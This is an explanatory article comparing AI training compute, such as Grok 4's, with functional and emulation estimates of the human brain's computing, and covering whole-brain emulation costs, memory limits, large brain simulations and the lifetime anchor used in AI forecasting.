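# Frontier AI computing compared with estimates of the human brain: what it implies for building and for emulating human-level minds

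## The two routes, the two estimates of the brain and the two kinds of computing cost

For decades, researchers have used the human brain to estimate how much computing a machine with human-level abilities would need. There are two broad ways to build such a machine. On the functional route, engineers design and train a system to perform human tasks without copying the brain's mechanisms, as with the language models behind today's chatbots. On the emulation route, known as whole brain emulation, researchers scan a brain in fine detail and run a software model of its inner workings.

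The amounts of computing involved do not obviously explain why the two routes have progressed so differently. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations to train its language model Grok 4, the largest known training run. That is about 500 times the 10^24 operations that, on one common estimate, a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Yet no computer has run a faithful emulation of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, places human emulation at the "proof-of-concept stage". Research groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain as feasibility tests, but with simplified biology, and nobody has a human wiring diagram to put into them. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to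 resolve the junctions between nerve cells measures about one cubic millimetre. Researchers have fully checked the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Comparing the two routes requires care about units and about what a computer would have to do to match a brain.

### Amounts, rates and powers of ten

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a format like scientific notation. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and rates in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s here but FLOPS in many older works.

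Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, lists two machines for scale. A V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10^17 FLOP/s. At those speeds, the V100 would need some 300 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and Fugaku would need about a month to perform the same total.

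These numbers are so large and uncertain that usually only the power of ten matters. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) larger than 10^15. People in this field generally treat estimates that differ by a factor of two or three as agreeing.

Counting FLOP leaves out other things a computer needs, above all memory and the capacity to move data, which is a serious omission for brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse-brain model needs around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern processor can deliver, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is three to seven times what that processor holds. They conclude that memory and the connections between processors limit mammal-scale simulations more than arithmetic does.

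### Training a model and using it

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. Engineers set these by running the network on a huge number of examples and adjusting the parameters a little each time, so that the output moves closer to the right one. The total FLOP used in this process is the model's training compute. Using the finished model takes further computation for every answer, which is called inference compute.

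Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each new token takes a pass through the network. In a simple network, each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass (Cotra 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*), so a billion parameters require about two billion FLOP per pass. The ratio varies with the design, and Cotra puts typical ratios between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter. Some large models also use only a small share of their parameters, the active parameters, for each token, so they need much less computation per token than their full size would suggest.

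Training a system takes far more computation than using it once, because training involves running it a great many times. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which trained on about 5 million games. So a computer fast enough to run a human-level system could exist while the resources to train one remain far out of reach. Older forecasts that estimated only the year when hardware would match the brain left out the computation needed for training.

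Researchers building an emulation would take as many of its parameters as possible from images of the brain's structure and recordings of its activity, and fit or infer the rest. Much of the work of making an emulation is therefore microscopy and image reconstruction, which a count of run-time FLOP does not include.

### Neurons, synapses and what FLOP/s can mean for a brain

A human brain contains roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses, or spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's axon, a thin projection that branches and ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that affect whether the receiving neuron fires its own spike. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and changes in them are one of the main ways experience has lasting effects on the brain.

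A figure in FLOP/s for the brain estimates what a digital computer would need to do a certain job, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic themselves. The figure depends heavily on the job. A computer that only has to perform tasks as well as a person does can leave out any biological process that does not affect the result, and can replace the others with methods that need less computation. A model of the brain itself has to include the processes that shape the brain's activity.

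### Matching what a brain does and reproducing how it does it

The usual terms for this difference come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that mimics its internal causal dynamics. Zanichelli and colleagues define the two terms more precisely. In their definition, a model is a simulation if it matches the target's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the processes behind them. It is an emulation if it matches those outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as the target, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

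Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the text's statistical patterns and write convincingly in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

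This thought experiment shows why text alone is a poor basis for recreating a particular person, but it does not show that a system trained on other data, and on much more of it, must fall short of human ability in general. A machine can do a person's job without having anyone's childhood memories. The functional route requires only that the system perform as well as people do, which is less than simulating an individual.

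Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in symbols. Suppose a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It also emulates the original if F and f are the same rule once the states of the two systems are paired one to one. The outputs then agree because the inner workings agree, not because someone chose G to make the outputs match.

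Applied strictly, this definition would exclude any chaotic system, because tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, so they suggest a softer test, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the noise already in the brain. The model's behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

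The computing an emulation requires depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor, and ignores the electronics underneath. A brain may have a similar level below which the details stop mattering, but nobody has established where it is, and each step down towards individual molecules multiplies the computing required. Even a model with all the right ingredients would only be a candidate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers have to measure by checking the model's predictions against the living brain.

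The two routes also require different kinds of knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole, only a complete database of its parts and knowledge of the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the running model even if the experimenters could not explain it. The functional route needs no scan or database of the brain, but someone has to find a design and a training method that produce the desired ability.

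### Two estimates, and where they come from

The functional estimate is the FLOP/s thought sufficient to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

Carlsmith uses the word "enough" deliberately and explains why with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and knows of only one existing bridge, can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the builder learns a number that is enough but not the smallest such number, because one example is little evidence of how efficient a bridge could be. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge is ill-posed. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s is meant to be enough for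 human-level performance, not the brain's true speed or the minimum required, and a cleverer design might need much less.

The emulation estimate is the FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain's internal dynamics in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated it for different levels of biological detail. For the levels that most of their workshop participants thought necessary, the estimates range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

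Both estimates are rates, but training has to be measured against a total amount of computation. The standard source for this is Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computation needed to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. One of its reference points, the lifetime anchor, is 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to reach full productivity.

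The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil separated the two kinds of estimate before any of these works appeared. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second. The lower figure is for functional simulation. Kurzweil scaled up from programs that reproduced the work of small regions, such as parts of the retina and the hearing system, got 10^14 to 10^15, and rounded up to 10^16 to be cautious. The higher figure is for uploading a particular person, including their knowledge and personality, which he thought might require a model of individual neurons and their parts. He assumed that 10^14 connections could each act once every five milliseconds, giving about 10^16 events per second, and allowed a thousand calculations for each event. Later authors have revised both figures, but a gap between them remains.

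Much confusion comes from putting both kinds of estimate in one list. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates, spans 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Some of that sixteen-order-of-magnitude spread reflects ignorance, and AI Impacts warns that several of the entries do not look credible. But the estimates also measure different things. The lowest comes from scaling up the image processing of the retina, a functional method, and the highest from treating protein structures inside cells as if each were a switch in a computer.

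### Which quantities to compare

Four comparisons are valid if amounts are kept separate from rates, and matching the brain is kept separate from copying it. The first is between a model's training compute, which is an amount, and the total computation in a human lifetime up to adulthood. The second is between the FLOP a model uses to produce one second's worth of text and the functional estimate for one second of brain activity. The third compares the functional estimate with the speed of existing hardware, to see whether current machines could run a human-level system if the software existed. The fourth compares the emulation estimate with the speed of the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that one of the biggest AI data centres, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor commonly used as a unit of AI computing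 capacity.

Training compute is an amount (FLOP) and an emulation estimate is a rate (FLOP/s), so they can't be compared directly, but dividing the amount by the rate gives the length of time the emulation could run. If memory and communication posed no obstacle, the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would run an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s for about 16 years, or one that needs 10^25 FLOP/s for 50 seconds.

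## How much computing an emulation of the human brain would need

Because nobody knows how much biology an emulation has to include, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing required at each of several levels of detail. They adapted the levels from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at their workshop. Level 1 represents thinking as high-level information processing, as classic AI programs do, and level 11 includes quantum interactions in and between molecules.

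The estimate for each level is the number of parts in the model multiplied by the FLOP needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second. Levels 1, 2 and 11 have no estimate.

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
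| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
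| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The range that Zanichelli and colleagues quote from the roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, covers levels 3 to 9. No foreseeable computer could run a level 10 emulation. Researchers simulate single ion channels (protein pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane) atom by atom, but a typical run covers picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply numbers for simpler neuron models, not to emulate a whole brain.

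These figures are rough even by the standards of the field, and Sandberg and Bostrom call them "quite debatable". The numbers in the level 4 row multiply to 10^19, but they print 10^18. For level 5, a second calculation in an appendix to the roadmap uses the same 10^15 compartments but gives a total of only 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times less than the 10^22 in the main table. Most of that gap looks like a unit error. The appendix uses 1,200 FLOP per second for each compartment, but the standard model of this kind needs up to about 1,200 per millisecond, which would raise the total to 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s.

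### Which level would be enough

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants appeared to agree that an emulation would require detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two others thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, even if mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala argued that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture all the effects of ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and random variation at synapses. The poll is the reason that 10^18 to 10^25 became the usual range, but it is weak evidence about the brain, because it covered little more than a dozen people, not all of them neuroscientists.

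Evidence of what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation would settle how much detail an emulation needs. In some systems, small and fast processes affect the larger ones only through a simple summary, so a model can use the summary and drop the rest. Physicists can predict a laser's behaviour without following each atom, for example. In other systems, such as turbulent fluids, small details keep changing the large-scale outcome and no summary works. If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, a short rule for how strongly each synapse responds could replace all of its chemistry. If it has none above the level of atoms, whole brain emulation is infeasible in practice. Researchers could look for scale separation by modelling a small piece of brain at the highest resolution they can manage, then simplifying the model until its behaviour changes.

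The level 3 estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's functional estimate, but the two figures mean different things. A level 3 model divides the brain into 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each and tracks only the average activity of each population. It would count as an emulation only if those averages captured everything that matters about the brain's mechanism. Carlsmith's figure is the speed he thinks is enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software, whether or not that software works like the brain. A level 3 model of a real brain could therefore fail completely without being evidence against his estimate. The match is also partly a coincidence of round numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that each population needs an update every ten milliseconds, and a step of one millisecond would have given 10^16 FLOP/s.

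### A worked case with neurons and synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues chose particular mathematical models of a neuron and a synapse, counted the operations in each, and scaled those counts up to the numbers of neurons and synapses in the human brain and several animals' brains.

Their simpler case, which they regard as a lower bound that captures minimal spiking behaviour, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. This model treats each neuron as a single point whose voltage rises with incoming signals and leaks away between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. After each spike, the synapses produce a response of fixed shape that rises and then fades.

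The "moderately complex" case uses Hodgkin-Huxley model neurons, which simulate the opening and closing of the ion channels that produce a spike. Each neuron has five compartments, enough to represent some of the processing in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a store of resources that runs down with use and recovers over time. A synapse in this model can weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after a burst of spikes.

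Both cases are clock-driven, meaning that the program updates every neuron and every synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. In the moderate case, a neuron takes about 345 FLOP per step and a synapse about 8. At 10,000 steps per second, that comes to 3.45×10^6 FLOP/s for each neuron and 8×10^4 for each synapse. The total for a human brain is then:

- Neurons: 8.6×10^10 × 3.45×10^6 = 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s
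- Synapses: 1.7×10^14 × 8×10^4 = 1.36×10^19 FLOP/s
- Together: about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total. Each one takes only about 8 FLOP per step, but a neuron has about 2,000 of them on average, so together they take about 16,000, compared with 345 for the neuron itself. The total therefore depends heavily on the number of synapses, which nobody knows well. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates for the whole brain from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which would put the moderate case between 8×10^18 and 8×10^19 FLOP/s.

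The simpler case saves most of its computation on neurons. At about 0.3 million FLOP/s per point neuron, all 86 billion come to 2.6×10^16 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the five-compartment neurons need. But a program that updates 1.7×10^14 synapses 10,000 times a second performs 1.7×10^18 updates, so the total passes 10^18 FLOP/s even if each update takes a single operation. That agrees with the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. (The 10^14 FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse brain appears to count only the neurons, so it probably understates the work in a clock-driven simulation.)

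The moderate case includes ion channels, which belong to the roadmap's level 5, yet it needs about 700 times less computing than the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s. This is mainly because it has five compartments per neuron, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10,000. Two to five are thought to be enough in many situations, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. With 500 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need about 3×10^19 FLOP/s, more than the synapses.

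Neither case includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that are the basis of learning. An emulation built this way could respond to events for a while but could not form new memories. Both cases also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons behave, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The figures cover only running the model. Fitting its parameters to recordings from a real brain would take more computing, which Zanichelli and colleagues did not try to estimate because it varies so much with the data and method.

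Simulating a body and a world for the emulation would add very little computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that rendering a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of what the moderate case requires.

### Why the headline speed of an AI chip does not apply

Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimates for the human brain with Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 H100s. Its theoretical speed is over 10^20 FLOP/s, but almost all of that comes from circuits that a brain simulation can hardly use. The moderate case would need about 14% of the theoretical speed, but this figure understates how much of Colossus the simulation would need.

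An H100 reaches its headline figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s with matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. They multiply dense blocks of numbers and do little else, which suits language models because their layers consist mostly of large, regular tables of parameters. The chip's general-purpose units can perform any sequence of operations but reach about 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, about a fifteenth of the headline figure. At 16-bit precision, which stores each number in half the space, they run about twice as fast.

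The brain's wiring is far too sparse for matrix units. In a table with a row and a column for each of the 86 billion neurons and an entry wherever one neuron connects to another, at most one cell in 40 million would be filled. A matrix unit working through the table would spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero. The synapses of the moderate case also each have their own history, so each one needs its own small calculation.

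Colossus's 100,000 H100s reach about 6.7×10^18 FLOP/s on their general-purpose units at 32-bit precision, about half of what the moderate case requires. Supplying the arithmetic would take about 209,000 H100s, even if every chip ran at its peak speed. Switching to 16-bit precision would raise Colossus to 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, still slightly less than required.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

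A clock-driven simulation wastes most of its work. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, according to recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. If a synapse receives one spike per second and the program updates it 10,000 times in that second, 9,999 of those updates only calculate the gradual decay of its state.

In an event-driven simulation, the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes, three quantities in the Tsodyks-Markram model decay exponentially, so the program can calculate their values after any interval in one step. Computing the three exponentials takes about 75 FLOP, and applying the new spike, passing the signal on and keeping track of times and addresses take another 20 or so, for a total of roughly 100 FLOP per synapse per spike. At one spike per second, a synapse therefore needs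 100 FLOP/s, 800 times less than the 80,000 FLOP/s needed in the clock-driven version. At three spikes per second, it needs about 270 times less.

The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. The table shows the moderate case at one spike per second. The last column triples the synaptic work to allow for the time a graphics processor loses fetching data from scattered places in memory.

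| | Clock-driven (FLOP/s) | Event-driven (FLOP/s) | Event-driven, with allowance for scattered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4×10^19 | 1.7×10^16 | 5×10^16 |
| Neurons | 3.0×10^17 | 3.0×10^17 | 3.0×10^17 |
| Total | 1.4×10^19 | 3.2×10^17 | 3.5×10^17 |

The total falls by a factor of about 40, and the neurons now account for most of it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving in this case as several orders of magnitude. But with the per-neuron figure above, the saving for a human brain cannot exceed a factor of 47, even if the synapses required no computing.

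Sending spikes between thousands of processors could double or triple the synaptic work again, though the size of this increase is uncertain for a model as detailed as the moderate case. Long-term plasticity might double the whole computation, but running at 16-bit precision would halve the computing needed for each operation, roughly offsetting that increase. If the overall reduction is between 10-fold and 50-fold, the emulation would need roughly 3×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

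This range is a rough estimate, and its lower end is optimistic. Some models of learning depend on the level of calcium inside each synapse, which changes continuously. If a program had to update that level a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, the calcium alone would take 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, more than everything else combined. At a hundred updates a second, it would take a tenth of that, which fits within the range.

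Zanichelli and colleagues point out that few simulation programs for graphics processors support event-driven methods, and that these methods save less computation in dense networks with high firing rates, where managing the events becomes a burden. Some chips are event-driven by design. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain's synapse count would take more than 1,300 of these systems.

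### Memory and the size of the machine

Event-driven simulation reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces memory. A synapse that has not received a spike for an hour still takes up memory, because the program needs the synapse's strength and target when the next spike comes.

In the moderate case a synapse takes about 16 bytes, so 1.7×10^14 of them fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Long-term plasticity roughly doubles this to more than 5 petabytes, because each synapse must also store traces of its recent activity. Storing some of the numbers at 16-bit precision reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. The saving is less than half because the addresses that identify which neurons a synapse connects need their full length. Sandberg and Bostrom used a cruder method and got similar amounts, 8 petabytes for a spiking network and 10 for electrophysiology.

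An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. The arithmetic, at 3×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, would need only 4,500 to 15,000 running at peak speed, so memory determines how large the machine has to be. Using fewer chips would require leaving out synapses. Many synapses are weak, and removing the weakest half or more might cut the total to between 1 and 2 petabytes. This gives the lower part of a plausible range of about 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after such pruning, and assuming that it does is a large step if the goal is to emulate a particular person faithfully.

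The chips must also read their memory fast enough. A clock-driven simulation reads all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. At about 3 terabytes per second for each H100, that would take about 9 million chips, far more than the arithmetic requires. Event-driven simulation removes most of this traffic. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the program moves 64 bytes each time, the traffic is about 11 petabytes a second, which 3,600 chips could handle under ideal conditions. But scattered reads typically achieve only 10 to 30% of the ideal speed, which raises the number to between 12,000 and 36,000. That is close to the number needed for storage, so a brain with a higher average firing rate might need more chips to read the data fast enough than to store it.

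Supercomputers' memory has grown much more slowly than their processing speed, which makes the balance between the two worse for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, a recent American machine. Processing speed increased by a factor of about 42,400 between the two, and memory capacity by a factor of only 540. Even so, El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74×10^18 FLOP/s, enough in theory to hold the event-driven version of the moderate case and do its arithmetic in real time.

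It would be hard to run the emulation much faster than real time. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would have to update 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step at peak speed and 16-bit precision. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds, running in real time leaves 100 microseconds per step for both the updates and all the communication between chips. Even if communication took no time, the emulation could not exceed about nine times real time.

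### What researchers have run

Human-scale simulations so far have used much simpler models than the moderate case. An early one covered the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time and reproduced a reflexive eye movement that the cerebellum controls.

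Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first simulation at the scale of the whole brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), they simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The speed people sometimes quote for this work, about 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of these three results and comes from a firing rate well above the brain's normal average.

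Those three results also suggest that much of a simulation's running time can go to work that does not depend on the number of spikes. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second roughly quadrupled the spikes but less than doubled the running time. On a straight line through those two points, about 49 of the 65 seconds would go to work unrelated to spikes. Lu and colleagues attribute their simulation's heavy computing demands to memory access and to the volume of spikes that the processors must exchange within milliseconds.

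Lu and colleagues simplified the brain heavily to fit it onto the machine. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another account of the same simulation, gives a time step of one millisecond, ten times longer than in the cases above, and 16 gigabytes of memory per processor. The cluster thus had about 224 terabytes of graphics memory, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues gave each cortical neuron 1,000 incoming synapses on average, although they note that the real number can reach 10,000. They also left out the delays between neurons, many types of receptor and ion channel, and all learning.

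The model's wiring was mostly statistical. Lu and colleagues scanned a co-author's brain with magnetic resonance imaging, divided it into about 24,000 small blocks, and used the scans to estimate how likely neurons in one block were to connect to neurons in another. They assigned individual connections at random according to those probabilities, then adjusted synapse strengths until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signal matched the scanner's.

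With the person at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. A high correlation was easier to reach because the model had been tuned to that signal and each block averages the activity of millions of neurons. In a harder test, which used a visual task, the group fitted the model's input to the activity in one visual region and let the signals spread from there. The average correlation fell to 0.53 over the whole brain and was 0.35 in the brainstem. Many different networks of neurons could produce such averages, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model's individual neurons behave like those of the person in the scanner.

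A different group simulated a much smaller brain region in more detail. In 2025 it ran a model of the entire mouse cortex, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the run used 145,728 computing nodes and reached an estimated 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. The human brain has more than 9,000 times as many neurons as this model.

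Feng and colleagues ran a larger simulation than the Fudan group's. It had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the nodes' combined peak speed of about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s.

Communication is one of the main reasons. The average message between processes in this simulation contained only 357 bytes, and network links approach their full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Their program therefore bundles messages going the same way. Real spikes also take time to travel, and a spike in the model arrives 76 steps after it leaves, on average, so the program can also send it early and keep computing in the meantime.

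To save memory, the program regenerates many synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, using a formula that always produces the same random-looking connections from the same starting number. This works because Feng and colleagues, like the Fudan group, derived their wiring from brain scans that do not show individual synapses, and filled in the rest by rule. No formula could regenerate a particular person's measured synapses, so an emulation of that person would have to store each one and change it as the emulation learned.

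## The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP and the training runs that passed it

The lifetime anchor combines Carlsmith's functional estimate of the brain's speed with Cotra's figure for the time an intelligent person takes to go from infancy to peak productivity, about one billion seconds or 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's figure is a speed that should be enough to run a human-level system, so 10^24 FLOP should be enough to run one through the first 32 years of life, given the right software. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the brain works at the same speed throughout childhood.

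### What Cotra used the anchor for

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of her six hypotheses, based on the lifetime anchor, is that training should take roughly as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up, because artificial learning methods should be about as efficient as human learning. Cotra gave this hypothesis a probability of about 5% and assigned most of the rest to hypotheses that require far more computation.

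Even if the hypothesis was right, Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough, so she raised the central figure about 1,000-fold, to 10^27. One reason was that existing models had learned from far more data than any person does without being close to transformative. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 on about 200.

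Model size also affects training compute in two ways. Cotra guessed that an artificial network would need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s to match it. A network that performs ten times as much computation per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, and more parameters require more training data. Training therefore takes roughly 100 times as much computation.

Cotra also drew on a brief comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use while running, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. Cotra thought training a model was more like making something than running it. Finally, babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects behave. Researchers would have to find a way to build that into a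 model, or the model would have to learn it.

Cotra called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary and put a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude around it. She then ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if a run of that size or slightly larger could produce a transformative model, some wealthy company would probably have trained one already. These adjustments removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability. In a 2022 summary of her work, Epoch AI gives the resulting median as about 10^28 FLOP.

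People who quote "the lifetime anchor" may therefore mean 10^24, 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4's training used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the original anchor, half of Cotra's raised figure and a twentieth of the final median.

Cotra saw two ways the hypothesis could be true. A transformative model might need only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, far less than the brain, and learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds. Or researchers might find a way for a very large model to learn from much less data than the trends predicted. She thought both were unlikely. She doubted the small model because it would mean that engineers had designed something far more efficient than the brains that evolution produced.

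### How to estimate the computation in a training run

For language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. The network first processes each token in a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. If the developers train on the same text more than once, its tokens count each time.

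GPT-3 makes a convenient example because OpenAI published both numbers. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11 ≈ 3.2×10^23 FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would take ten years to perform as much computation as GPT-3's training used, which was a little under a third of the lifetime anchor.

For sparse models, the formula counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion for each token. It trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.0×10^24 FLOP, almost exactly one lifetime. Counting all 236 billion parameters would make the result 11 times too high.

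Many companies no longer publish these numbers. If the hardware is known, researchers can instead estimate a run's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50% for typical large runs.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggests that training used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at peak for 95 days would perform 6.4×10^25 FLOP. At 30 to 50% of peak, the total is between 1.9×10^25 and 3.2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25.

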